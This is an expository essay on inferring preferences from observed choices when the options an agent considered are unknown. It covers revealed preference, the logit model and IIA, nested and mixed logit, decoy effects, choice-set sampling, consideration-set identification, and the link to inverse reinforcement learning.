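# Inferring preferences from choices when the agent generates its own options

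## What a choice reveals, and what it leaves hidden

Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers all try to infer what people value from what they choose. This requires knowing what options a person had, but an observer often sees only the one she picked. The observer knows least about the alternatives when the person thought of them herself, as people do when deciding how to spend a free afternoon. Several disciplines have studied this problem, mostly in separate literatures and using different terms.

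*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The supermarket stocks an expensive packet in flashy packaging and a cheap one in dull packaging with more peanuts inside. She notices only the flashy packet, so she buys it. A robot learning her tastes from her purchases assumes that she noticed both, and infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

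The inference is reasonable if the shopper compared both packets, since someone who does that and picks the smaller, more expensive one presumably likes something about it. The mistake is in the assumption about what she compared. Her purchase couldn't have revealed it, because someone who had compared both packets and loved flashy packaging would have bought the same one.

### The revealed-preference argument

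Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, as the robot does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean a subjective comparison in which an agent values one thing above another. Utility is a number that expresses how much the agent values an option, with a higher number for the option she prefers. Machine learning researchers call the same quantity reward. Economists once took utility to measure pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference through choice alone, without mentioning mental states.

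On the standard theory, an agent reveals that she prefers x to y if she chooses x when y is available. Each choice therefore ranks the chosen option above every option she passed over, and enough choices from enough different sets yield a ranking of everything. The theory also gives a test of whether her choices are consistent. If she takes x on Monday with y available, and y on Tuesday with x available, no single strict ranking fits both days, and the theory attributes the reversal to irrationality.

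Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out in *Revealed Attention* that the argument tacitly assumes the agent considers every available option. Their example is a person using a search engine who reads only the first page of results and picks the best item there. If the item she would have liked most is on page three, an observer who counts every result as available will get her ranking wrong, even though she has a settled preference and follows it among the results she has read. If the order of the results changes and her choice changes with it, the observer may well call her irrational too.

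More observations of the same kind may not reveal what a person prefers. The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a deliberately cautious rule for judging what is good for people from their choices, under which y is better for someone than x if she sometimes chooses y when x is available and never chooses x when y is. Masatlioglu and colleagues gave the counterexample of a supermarket with two aisles. Products x and y come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and the store puts y in the first aisle whenever it has y in stock. A customer who prefers x but only walks down the first aisle will never buy x while y is in stock, and she will buy y whenever the store has just those two. The rule then ranks y above x, although she prefers x. Bernheim and Rangel had allowed that an analyst who knows that a person believes she is choosing from some other set should take this into account, but it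 is difficult to know what she believes.

A strict follower of Samuelson could deny that any of these observers has made a mistake. If preference is only a pattern in choices, then the shopper's thoughts are irrelevant. She takes the flashy packet when both are on the shelf, and that is all "prefers" means. Some economists hold a position close to this. The problem with it appears when someone uses the inferred preference. If the shop moves the dull packet to eye level, the prediction may fail, and if the robot does the shopping, it will bring home the peanuts she would have rejected. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and others who treat preferences as states of mind reply that choices also depend on beliefs, and that an agent who does not know an option exists cannot act on her liking for it. Whatever the right account of preference, asking what an unseen choice set hides makes sense only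 if preferences can differ from choices.

Knowing the choice set doesn't guarantee a sound inference either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest, Erna, who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but would take it if there were also an orange. An observer who knew what was in both baskets would still infer that she prefers nothing to an apple and an apple to nothing, because the rest of the basket determines whether taking the apple is impolite. The revealed-preference argument therefore requires that the observer know the choice set and that the options keep their meaning from one set to the next.

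### Between everything and nothing

How much a choice reveals depends on how many options the agent compared. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) describes the two extremes. If the agent compared every available option, her choice shows that she prefers the one she took to all the others. If she considered only one option, she would have chosen it whatever her preferences were, so an observer learns nothing about them.

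In most choices, people compare some of the available options but not all of them. Suppose a shop sells ten kinds of jam and a customer compares three before buying one. Her purchase is evidence that she prefers that jam to the other two she compared, but not to the remaining seven. An observer who assumes that she compared all ten will attribute to her seven judgements she never made, and she might have decided some of them the other way.

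An observer cannot tell from a choice alone how many of the feasible options the agent considered. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that someone can always claim the agent picked an option because she ignored everything else, and that if nothing constrains this claim, any preference fits any record of choices. Even an agent whose choices never contradict one another may be ranking the whole feasible set or noticing only one option each time.

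Econometricians call this a problem of identification, as distinct from the problem of having too little data. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) asks what a researcher could learn about a quantity of interest if she knew the entire distribution from which the data come. Preferences are identified if unlimited data of a given kind would single out one set of them. More observations reduce sampling error, but they don't fix a failure of identification. If a million shoppers all overlook the cheap peanuts, the robot will be as wrong as it was after observing one shopper, and much more confident. Under partial identification, the data rule out some sets of preferences but leave more than one possibility.

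The ambiguity extends to theories of how people choose. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many models of choice can be rewritten as special cases of a single model, in which an agent takes the best of the options she pays attention to. Choices that fit one of those models can therefore also be explained by what she noticed. Reassuringly, the paper also shows that the limited-attention version supports the tastes that the other methods elicit.

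### Three sets, and three ways to lose sight of one

We can distinguish three sets of options. The feasible set contains every option open to the agent, whether or not she thinks of it. The choice set, which economists and marketing researchers also call the consideration set, contains the options she actually compared before choosing. The assumed set contains the options the observer assumes she compared. In the supermarket example, the feasible and assumed sets each contained two packets of peanuts, but the choice set contained only one.

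The robot's assumption was ordinary. According to Barseghyan and colleagues, analysts who cannot see choice sets most commonly assume, often without saying so, that every agent compared the whole feasible set or some known part of it. This assumption enters the calculation directly because the logit model, the standard statistical tool, calculates the probability that an agent picks an option by weighing it against everything else in the set.

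An assumed set can also leave out an option the agent did compare. If she picks that option, the observer can tell that the set was wrong, and Freedman and colleagues argue that a robot in this position should fall back on some safe default behaviour. The peanut error can't be detected this way, because the packet she bought was in the assumed set.

Choice sets can be unknown to an observer for different reasons. One is that nobody recorded them. A researcher may not know which colleges admitted a student, whether a commuter's bus line was out of service that morning, or which hospitals a referring doctor offered an English patient. Barseghyan and colleagues collect these cases and treat them as missing data. The options existed whether or not the chooser thought of them, and a better survey would have recorded them.

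In other cases the agent overlooked some of the available options. A buyer of a personal computer has not heard of every model on the market, and no sales record shows which ones she had heard of. Households may stay with their electricity supplier without ever looking at a rival. Search takes effort, people are loyal to brands and attention is limited, so the choice set depends on what goes on in the agent's mind. But the analyst still knows that whatever the buyer considered was on the finite list of computers for sale.

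There is no such list when the agent generates her own options. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, describe a traveller who has missed a train and must decide how to spend the time until the next one. She might visit a coffee bar or buy a newspaper, but she picks from the few things that occurred to her. Most experiments on decision-making have left out option generation by supplying the options, and philosophers have mostly neglected it too. *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, observes that theories of intending, choosing and acting start from a well-defined set of options, and that philosophical work on where the set comes from is scarce.

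### Why self-generated options are the hardest case

At any moment a person could do an almost unlimited number of things, nearly all of which she will never consider. Kalis and colleagues give the examples of standing on one's head, buying seven cans of tomatoes and buying eight. An observer who tries to list the options she is assumed to have has no existing list to work from and no obvious place to stop.

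It is unclear what counts as a single option. Someone planning a holiday may first choose between camping, a cruise and a rented cottage, and only after settling on the cottage decide between France and Germany. If she picks France, Kalis and colleagues would say she chose both a cottage over a cruise and a French cottage over a German one, at different levels of the same decision. An observer who treats the two stages as a single list of options will conclude that she compared a German cottage with a particular cruise, which she may never have done.

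Agents can also generate options that are not feasible. Kalis and colleagues define an option as a mental representation of an action that the agent treats as a candidate. A visitor to Amsterdam may plan to see Rembrandt's *Night Watch* tomorrow without knowing that the museum will be closed. Seeing the painting is one of her options, although she cannot do it. Econometric models usually define the choice set as part of the feasible set, but that definition fails here because it excludes an option she considered. An observer who knows about the closure and removes the museum from the assumed set would leave out something the visitor compared with the alternatives.

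The deepest difficulty is that what comes to mind may depend on what the agent values. This happens to some extent even when options come from a list. Molinari notes that the same unobserved traits, such as parents' religious commitments when they choose a school, may shape both what people want and which options they consider. The dependence is probably routine when agents generate their own options. Kalis and colleagues suggest that a person who dislikes films will glance at the cinema listings without ever thinking of going, while someone with a strong need for company will think of calling a friend whenever she has a free hour, and someone driven by achievement will think of the unfinished manuscript.

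Suppose a woman with a free evening calls a friend, and an observer infers that she would rather talk than work on her manuscript. She may never have considered the manuscript at all. Perhaps it didn't come to mind because she cares little about it, in which case the observer is right about her preference but wrong to assume she compared the two options. Or perhaps she cares about it a great deal and had simply left it at the office. The observer sees the same phone call in both cases. An option's absence from her thoughts may be evidence about her values, but an observer can use that evidence only with some account of how options come to mind. That account may have to be fairly complex, because Morris et al. distinguish two types of value, one used in generating options and another in choosing among them.

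### Demonstrations as choices

The same problem arises in machine learning when people teach robots by example. A demonstration is a recorded course of action, such as the route a person steers across a room, from which an observer tries to infer what the agent values. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods use demonstrations to infer a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a reward to whatever the agent might do or bring about. Many of these methods treat the demonstration as a choice from all the courses of action the person could have shown, and infer that it probably scores well by her standards.

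The person came up with her own course of action, perhaps after considering a few others, instead of choosing from a list. Freedman and colleagues describe a robot that observes the demonstration a person gave but has to assume which others she could have given. It can go wrong by assuming she has skills she lacks or by overlooking a bias that kept her from seeing some options. In their simulations, some wrong assumptions did no harm on average, while others led the robot to infer the opposite of the truth.

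## The logit model and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

A commuter who drives on Monday and takes the bus on Tuesday, with both available each day, fails the revealed-preference test of consistency. But perhaps something changed that the observer couldn't see, such as the weather or how late she was running. The random utility model formalises this explanation by assuming that the agent always picks the option with the highest utility, but that the observer can't see part of that utility and treats it as random.

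*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) traces the random utility model to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who suggested in 1927 that a person draws a utility function at random each time she chooses and then maximises it. Economists like the model because the same mathematics also describes a population of people whose tastes differ but stay fixed. If a researcher draws people at random from this population and offers each a single choice, the randomness comes only from who is drawn, not from how anyone behaves.

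The utility of option j is U_j = v_j + e_j, where v_j depends on things the observer can measure, such as price or travel time, and e_j, the taste shock, covers everything else. The agent picks j from her choice set C if U_j is the largest utility in C, which happens when e_k − e_j is smaller than v_j − v_k for every other option k in C. To calculate the probability of that choice, the observer must assume a probability distribution for the shocks.

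### Deriving the logit formula

The logit model assumes that the shocks are independent across options and that each one follows the Gumbel distribution, which McFadden calls the Weibull:

Prob(e ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x))

This distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Its main advantage is that it leads to a simple formula.

Suppose j's shock happens to equal t. Option j then beats option k if e_k is below t + v_j − v_k, which has probability exp(−exp(−(t + v_j − v_k))). Because the shocks are independent, the probability that j beats all its rivals is the product of these terms. Multiplying by the density of j's own shock, exp(−t) exp(−exp(−t)), and adding up over every possible t gives

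P(j from C) = ∫ exp(−t) exp(−A exp(−t)) dt, where A is the sum of exp(v_k − v_j) over every k in C, including j.

Substituting s = exp(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−As) from zero to infinity, which is 1/A. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(v_j) gives the logit formula:

P(j from C) = exp(v_j) / sum over k in C of exp(v_k)

McFadden showed a few years before his survey that if the shocks are independent and identically distributed, only the Gumbel distribution yields this formula. According to *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture notes, the proof of uniqueness also needs a technical condition called translation completeness.

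Machine-learning researchers call the formula softmax or Boltzmann rationality. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine-learning researchers independently arrived at the same choice probabilities for decisions made over time.

Suppose a customer compares three jams whose utilities, v, are 2, 1 and 0. Under the formula, she will buy them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. An observer who sees only her purchases can infer the differences in utility. She buys the first jam about 2.7 times as often as the second, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, which is the difference between their utilities.

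The observer can recover only differences in v, because adding the same number to every v leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The unit of v is also a convention, because someone with strong preferences and large shocks can have the same choice probabilities as someone with weak preferences and small shocks. The formula above sets the unit by fixing the variance of each shock at π²/6, a special case of the general expression in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*.

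### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Dividing the formula for j by the formula for k cancels the denominator:

P(j from C) / P(k from C) = exp(v_j − v_k)

The choice set C no longer appears, so the odds between two options don't depend on what else the agent could have chosen. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If the shop runs out of the third jam, the customer buys the other two 73% and 27% of the time, and the odds are still 2.7 to 1.

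In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from this property, taking as an axiom that the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available. Suppose every option has some chance of being picked, and take any option b as a benchmark. Define w(j) as the odds of j against b when the agent can choose only between those two. By the axiom, the odds of j against b are w(j) in every larger set that contains both, and the odds of k against b are w(k), so the odds of j against k are w(j)/w(k). Since the probabilities in a set add to one, the probability of j is w(j) divided by the sum of the w's in the set. Writing v for the logarithm of w gives the logit formula again.

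Luce's derivation doesn't use shocks or maximisation. An agent could satisfy his axiom by choosing at random with probabilities proportional to w, without computing which option is best. Block and Marschak proved in 1960 that any choice probabilities of Luce's form can also come from a random utility model, so an observer can't tell from choices alone which account is true.

The axiom doesn't determine how w depends on an option's features. Econometricians usually let v be a weighted sum of measured attributes, which requires further assumptions. Breitmoser (2021), in *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit*, identifies four conditions, including IIA, that are together necessary and sufficient for McFadden's version when every option has a positive probability.

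IIA makes forecasting easy. A company that knows the market shares of existing jams and can estimate v for a new one can predict the new jam's sales before anyone has bought it. But IIA also implies that the new jam will take customers from the others in proportion to their current shares, which is often false.

### Red buses and blue buses

Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that Luce's axiom handles similar options badly. In the best-known version of his objection, as Bierlaire presents it in *Nested logit models*, a traveller chooses between a car and a bus that take equally long. Their utilities are equal, so the logit formula gives each a probability of 1/2. If the bus company then paints half its buses red and half blue, and the analyst lists them as separate options, all three utilities are equal and the formula gives each option 1/3.

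The model therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus when a blue bus is added, even though it differs from the red bus only in colour. We would expect the car to keep its share of 1/2 and each bus to get 1/4. The odds of choosing the car over the red bus should then rise from 1 to 2, but IIA requires them to stay at 1.

The error comes from assuming that the shocks are independent. The shock to the red bus includes everything unmeasured about taking a bus that day, such as a dislike of waiting in the rain, and nearly all of that applies to the blue bus too. A traveller who rejects one will almost certainly reject the other. The logit model instead draws an independent shock for each bus, so adding the blue bus makes it more likely that at least one bus is preferred to the car.

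The same problem arises with any continuous distribution, not just the Gumbel. If three options have equal v's and independent shocks drawn from the same distribution, each is chosen a third of the time by symmetry. McFadden makes a more general point with the example of a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. He argues that no formula that uses only the average utility of each option can get such cases right, because average utilities don't show which options resemble each other.

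The logit model's predictions also depend on how finely the analyst divides the options. If she lists fifty French cottages separately instead of as one option, the model predicts more cottage holidays. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out in *LESS is More* that the same problem arises with the possible movements of a robot arm.

### Nested logit, probit and mixed logit

Econometricians have developed several models that allow for similarity. In a nested logit model, the analyst sorts the options into groups, called nests, and lets the shocks within a nest be correlated. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, gives a formula for one option that stands alone and two that share a nest. For the car and the two buses it says

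P(car) = exp(v_car) / (exp(v_car) + [exp(v_red/(1−σ)) + exp(v_blue/(1−σ))]^(1−σ))

where σ measures how similar the buses are in the respects the analyst can't observe. When all the utilities are equal, this simplifies to 1/(1 + 2^(1−σ)). If σ is 0, the car's probability is 1/3, as in the ordinary logit model. If σ is 0.5 it is about 0.41, and as σ approaches 1 it approaches 1/2. The analyst can estimate σ from data instead of guessing it. But she has to choose the nests, and within each nest IIA still holds. If some red buses are express services that resemble one another more than they resemble the rest, one big nest of buses has the original problem on a smaller scale.

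A probit model replaces the Gumbel shocks with normally distributed ones, and the analyst can let any pair of them be correlated. This is more flexible than sorting options into nests, but harder to compute because the choice probabilities have no simple formula. In 1976 McFadden considered the model impractical for more than four options. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, proposed a feasible way to estimate a version with correlated shocks and tastes that vary from person to person.

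Mixed logit keeps the Gumbel shocks but lets people differ in how much they care about each attribute. The analyst applies the logit formula to each possible set of tastes and averages the results over the population. Suppose half of all commuters nearly always drive and the other half nearly always take a bus. In the second group, the red and blue buses have equal utilities, so equal numbers of passengers take each. Over the whole population, the car's share is 1/2 and each bus's share is 1/4, as they should be, even though IIA still holds within each group.

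That works because the commuters have different tastes. It doesn't help with a single commuter who is evenly torn between driving and taking the bus and whose mood varies from day to day. Once we fix her tastes, the model again gives her a 1/3 chance of driving when the buses come in two colours. This matters to an analyst who wants to learn one person's preferences rather than predict a city's traffic.

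### Regularity and decoys

The models above differ in how adding an option changes the odds between the others, but in all of them the addition can't make any other option more likely to be chosen. This property is called regularity. Formally, if a set A is part of a larger set B, the probability of choosing an option x from A is at least as high as the probability of choosing it from B.

Every random utility model implies regularity, whatever the distribution of the shocks. If x is the best option in B for a given draw of the utilities, it is also the best in the smaller set A for that draw. So x is chosen from A at least as often as from B. The argument requires only that adding an option doesn't change the utilities of the options already there.

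People sometimes have good reasons to violate regularity. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) repeats an example of a woman in a small town choosing between two hats. If the shop gets a duplicate of one of them, she becomes more likely to buy the other, because she doesn't want a hat that somebody else could buy. As with Erna's last apple, the meaning of taking one item depends on what else is in the set. Still, Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disconfirmed.

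Huber and his co-authors set out to find violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films and television sets, each described by two attributes. In every category, one option, the target, was better on one attribute and its competitor was better on the other. In the beer question, the target was 80 cents cheaper and the competitor was 20 points higher in quality. Some students also saw a decoy, which was clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. For example, a decoy beer could have the same price as the target but slightly lower quality, which would leave students no reason to choose it over the target.

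Without a decoy, 44% of students chose the target, Car A. When the researchers added a decoy that Car A beat, Car A's share rose to 66%. No nested logit, probit or mixed logit model can produce that increase except as sampling error.

The effect was much smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks after the first test, 93 students answered again with the decoys removed. The target's share was 56% with the decoys and 53% without them. Excluding the 2% of choices in which a student had picked the decoy, preferences differed between the two sessions in 109 cases, and in 63% of those the student chose the target when the decoy was present. Huber and colleagues suggest that many students repeated their earlier answers, which would hide some of the effect. Later work found that the effect typically disappears when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading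 numerical ratings. This limits how much decoys matter in shops, but regularity still doesn't hold as a general law.

The study suggests that the decoy may draw attention to the attribute on which the target is better, or make the competitor's advantage look smaller by widening the range of qualities. It also suggests that students may have made the easy comparison between target and decoy and avoided the hard one with the competitor. If so, they didn't compare all three options, and an analyst who assumed they had would be wrong about the choice set as well as the shocks.

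### Knowing the choice set is a separate assumption

Relaxing IIA does not fix every serious problem with the logit model. An analyst who applies the logit formula also assumes that she knows which options to include in the denominator and that an option's presence in the choice set is independent of the taste shocks. Neither assumption concerns how similar the options are, and standard nested logit, probit and mixed logit models make both.

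Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) demonstrate this with simulated data in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*. They created 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options. The true weight on the options' measured attribute was 2, and everyone followed the logit formula, so IIA held exactly within each person's choice set. They then removed one random option from the sets of 30% of the people and estimated the weight as if everyone still had all five. The logit estimate was too low by 0.53 on average.

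Mixed logit also gave wrong estimates. It put the average weight 0.27 too low and the standard deviation across people at about 0.5, although everyone had the same tastes. An analyst would mistake differences in people's available options for differences in their preferences. When everyone had all five options, both models gave nearly correct averages.

The assumptions are easy to confuse because a wrong choice set can make people appear to violate IIA. Crawford and colleagues describe the error in terms of IIA violations. If the analyst lists five options for everyone, the odds between two of them depend on which options a person was missing. But each simulated person obeyed IIA among the options she had. The remedy is to correct the list, because allowing correlated shocks would leave it wrong.

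Even an analyst who knows every choice set exactly can misestimate preferences if the sets depend on the shocks. Crawford and colleagues treat this as a different kind of problem, similar to sample selection, in which the cases a researcher sees are unrepresentative. Suppose the woman deciding how to spend a free evening values calling a friend and watching a film equally on average. She always thinks of the film, but she thinks of calling the friend only when she is in an unusually sociable mood, meaning that the shock to calling is above its median.

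On evenings when she thinks of both the call and the film, she calls the friend 75% of the time, because that is how often a shock from the top half of a distribution beats an independent draw from the whole distribution. An observer who had a perfect record of what came to mind each evening and applied the logit formula to those evenings would conclude that the call is worth log 3, or about 1.1, more than the film, when the true difference is zero. A probit model would also give him a wrong answer unless he modelled how the friend came to mind.

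The assumption allows choice sets to depend on things the analyst measures. For example, a shop can stock more expensive jam in rich neighbourhoods without violating it, provided the analyst observes the prices. The assumption fails when the unmeasured part of a person's taste also affects which options she compares.

### Sampling from a large choice set

IIA is often false, but it makes large choice sets easier to handle. A model of where people live may have to include every dwelling in a city, and Daly, Hess and Dekker note that choice sets with tens of thousands of options require a lot of computer time and storage. McFadden proved in 1978 that if the logit model is correct, the analyst can leave most of the options out.

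For each person in the data, the analyst draws a small set D from the full choice set C. She usually makes sure that D contains the option the person chose; if it doesn't, she drops that observation. Let π(D given j) be the probability that her procedure would draw D if the person had chosen j. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person chose j, given that the analyst drew D, is

π(D given j) P(j from C) / sum over k in D of π(D given k) P(k from C)

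Each P in this expression has the same denominator, the sum over all of C, and it cancels. What remains is

exp(v_j + ln π(D given j)) / sum over k in D of exp(v_k + ln π(D given k))

This is a logit formula on the small set, with ln π(D given j) added to each utility. As the number of people grows, estimates based on it converge to the true preferences. The procedure must satisfy McFadden's positive conditioning property, which means that if it could draw D when the person chose one member of D, it could also draw D if she had chosen any other member.

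The correction often makes no difference. If D consists of the chosen dwelling and one other picked at random from the rest of the city, π is the same for both, so the added terms cancel.

The correction matters when the analyst samples unevenly. Suppose a city has 900 flats and 100 houses, and the analyst always pairs the chosen dwelling with a random one of the other type. If the buyer chose a particular flat, the chance of drawing a particular house is 1/100. If she had chosen that house, the chance of drawing that flat would have been 1/900. The correction therefore adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the flat's utility relative to the house's. If buyers don't care about the type of dwelling, flats will still be the chosen member of nine pairs out of ten, because there are nine times as many of them. Without the correction, the analyst would conclude that buyers strongly prefer flats.

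The proof relies on IIA to make the denominators cancel. Guevara and Ben-Akiva point out that IIA easily fails in just the cases where sampling is most useful. For example, neighbouring homes share unmeasured features such as a view or a noisy road, so their shocks are correlated. Guevara and Ben-Akiva extend the method beyond the logit model.

McFadden's theorem applies when the analyst samples the options, so it doesn't solve the problem of self-generated options, even though someone who thinks of three ways to spend an evening has also, in a sense, sampled from a much larger set. The theorem assumes that the person compared everything in C, so that the choice probabilities have the sum over C in the denominator. The analyst then discards some of the options using a procedure she designed, so she knows π. When the agent does the sampling, the agent's choice probabilities generally don't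 follow the logit formula on C, and the observer doesn't know how likely each option was to come to mind.

Suppose a customer compares three of a shop's ten jams and buys one. An analyst who knows which three she compared can randomly drop one of the two she rejected and still estimate preferences correctly from many such customers. If he instead pairs her purchase with a random jam from the other nine, seven times out of nine he will pick one she never compared. Adding ln π won't correct for this, because π depends on how he drew his sample, not on which jams she compared.

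## Why an unobserved choice set hides preferences

An analyst who doesn't know which jams a customer compared can still write down a formula for how often she will buy each one. He works out what she would do with every possible choice set and averages the results, giving more weight to the likelier sets. Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, gave economists the general form:

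P(j) = sum over C of P(C) × P(j from C)

Here P(C) is the probability that the customer compares exactly the options in C, and P(j from C) is the probability that she picks j when she compares those options. Her tastes determine P(j from C), for example through the logit formula. P(C) depends on things like where the jars stand and what she remembers.

We observe only the left-hand side of the equation, the sales. On the right, tastes and the formation of choice sets enter only through their product, so we can make one factor larger and the other smaller and still match the sales. With three jams, the market shares add up to one, so the sales provide two independent numbers. But three jams can form seven choice sets, which have six independent probabilities, and the two differences in utility bring the total to eight unknowns.

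Like the standard logit model, the formula assumes that the choice set is independent of the taste shocks. Barseghyan and colleagues drop that assumption, which adds still more unknowns. Econometricians who work with real data therefore add assumptions. They then either average over the possible choice sets, as Manski did, or make the unknown sets cancel out, an approach Crawford and colleagues trace to McFadden's 1978 work.

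### How an overlooked option reverses a preference

Suppose a customer always notices jam A but notices jam B only half the time, regardless of her tastes that day. She prefers B by a utility difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. Under the logit formula, she picks B two-thirds of the time when she notices both. When she misses B, she takes A. So she buys B on 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 of her visits and A on the other 2/3.

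An observer who assumes she always saw both jams finds that she chose A twice as often as B and infers that A is better by ln 2, when in fact B is better by that amount.

Other combinations of attention and taste produce the same sales:

| Chance she notices B | Chance she picks B when she sees both | Implied preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | A better by 0.69 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | None |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | B better by 0.69 |
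| 0.4 | 5/6 | B better by 1.61 |

The first two numbers in each row multiply to 1/3, and the observer sees only this product. If the shop moves B to eye level so that everyone notices it, B's share will stay at 1/3 if the first row is correct and double to 2/3 if the third row is correct.

This mistake can occur even when the preference is strong. A customer who notices B less than half the time will buy A more often than B, however much she prefers B, because she can't buy B on visits when she doesn't notice it.

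### Overlooked options can look like similar ones

The customer's observed choices can violate IIA even if she follows the logit formula exactly within each choice set. Suppose the shop adds jam C, which she always notices and likes exactly as much as A. When she misses B, she buys A and C half the time each. When she sees all three, she buys A, B and C with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Averaging the two cases gives probabilities of 3/8 for A, 1/4 for B and 3/8 for C. The odds of A over B were 2 to 1 before C arrived and are now 1.5 to 1, whereas IIA requires them to stay the same.

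The test shows that something is wrong with the simple logit model but not what. C took 44% of A's sales and only 25% of B's. An analyst would expect the same pattern if A and C were similar, say because both were strawberry. A nested logit model that puts A and C in one nest, sets the similarity parameter σ to about 0.415 and sets A's utility ln 2 above B's reproduces these shares exactly, along with the shares for every pair of jams. An analyst who fitted this model would wrongly conclude that A and C are alike and that the customer prefers both to B.

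He could expose the mistake by offering B alone. A customer who overlooks B half the time would then buy nothing on half her visits, which the nested model does not predict.

Choices that satisfy Luce's axiom may still not reveal preferences. A customer might notice only one jam on each visit, with a probability proportional to its prominence among the jams on sale, and buy it. Her purchases would satisfy the axiom exactly, but the "utilities" an analyst estimated from them would be the logarithms of prominence and would not reflect her tastes.

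### What a change of menu can reveal

Some of this ambiguity disappears if the observer can watch the same person choose from different menus (sets of available options) and knows what is on each menu. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, proved this for an agent who has a fixed ranking of the options and notices each option x with probability g(x), independently of which others she notices. She takes the best option she notices, or nothing if she notices none, as when someone walks away from a shop or abstains from a vote (examples from the working-paper version, Manzini and Mariotti 2012).

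She chooses x from menu M when she notices x and misses everything better:

P(x from M) = g(x) × product of (1 − g(z)) over every z in M that she ranks above x

We can't infer her ranking from her choices on one menu. Suppose she takes x 50% of the time, y 30% of the time and nothing 20% of the time. If she prefers x to y, then g(x) must be 0.5. She takes y only when she misses x, so 0.5 × g(y) = 0.3 and g(y) is 0.6. If she prefers y to x, then g(y) is 0.3 and 0.7 × g(x) = 0.5, so g(x) is about 0.714. Both rankings also imply that she takes nothing 20% of the time.

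The same calculation works for any number of options. The observer picks an arbitrary ranking and sets g for the top option to its choice probability. For each lower option, he sets g to its choice probability divided by the probability that she took nothing ranked above it. These values of g are valid as long as she sometimes takes each option and sometimes takes nothing. With ten options, all of the more than 3.6 million possible rankings fit her choices.

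If she prefers x, removing it from the menu raises y's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, because she sometimes took x when she would otherwise have taken y. If she prefers y, the presence of x never kept her from taking y, so y's probability stays at 0.3 when x is removed. In this model, removing an option raises the probabilities of everything ranked below it and has no effect on anything ranked above it. In the logit model, by contrast, removing any option raises the probabilities of all the others.

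How often an agent chooses an option is a poor guide to how she ranks it. Suppose she prefers a to c and c to b, and independently notices a, c and b with probabilities 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. Offered a and b, she chooses b more often, by 54% to 40%. Adding c to the menu leaves a at 40% but lowers b to about 11%. An observer who inferred her preferences from these frequencies would conclude that she prefers b to a in the first case and a to b in the second, although her ranking is the same in both.

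The observer can also work out g without knowing the ranking, by counting how often she takes nothing. From a menu of a and b, she takes nothing with probability (1 − g(a))(1 − g(b)). Multiplying this by the corresponding probability for a and c, then dividing by the one for b and c, gives (1 − g(a))². If she takes nothing 20% of the time from a and b, 25% from a and c, and 20% from b and c, the result is 0.25, so g(a) is 0.5.

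Manzini and Mariotti proved that an observer who knows the choice probabilities for every possible menu can recover a unique ranking and a unique g for every option. The observer can also test the model, since it implies, for instance, that removing one option has the same effect on another regardless of what else is on the menu.

In their model, the effect of adding a red bus to a choice between a train and a blue bus also depends on which the traveller prefers. Suppose she notices each option half the time, independently, and picks at random between the buses if she notices both. If she prefers the train, adding the red bus lowers the odds of the blue bus over the train, as Debreu's argument requires. But if she prefers buses, those odds rise from 2 to 1 to 3 to 1, because she now takes the train only when she notices neither bus.

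### What the identification result assumes

The result depends on g staying the same when the menu changes. Manzini and Mariotti also prove that if g can vary freely from menu to menu, every ranking fits every set of choice probabilities, even when the observer has seen all the menus. When the probability of choosing y rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after x disappears, perhaps she preferred y all along and became more likely to notice it on a less crowded shelf. Manzini and Mariotti defend the assumption that g stays fixed with evidence that shoppers' consideration of different brands is at most weakly correlated. This gives the assumption some support for brands in a shop, but it doesn't establish that attention is independent of the menu in general.

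The result also needs a record of the occasions when she took nothing. Manzini and Mariotti consider an agent who keeps looking until she notices something. With two options, both rankings then fit her choices, each with infinitely many values of g. Removing one option doesn't help, because she always ends up taking the other. A shop that records only its sales has a similar gap, since its records omit the people who left without buying.

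Even perfect choice data can't distinguish an agent who notices option x with probability g(x) from one who notices every option but is only in the mood for x with probability g(x). Manzini and Mariotti suggest how the two agents would differ. A customer who is mistakenly served a dish she ranks above the one she ordered will be pleased if she had overlooked it on the menu, but not if she had seen it and wasn't in the mood for it.

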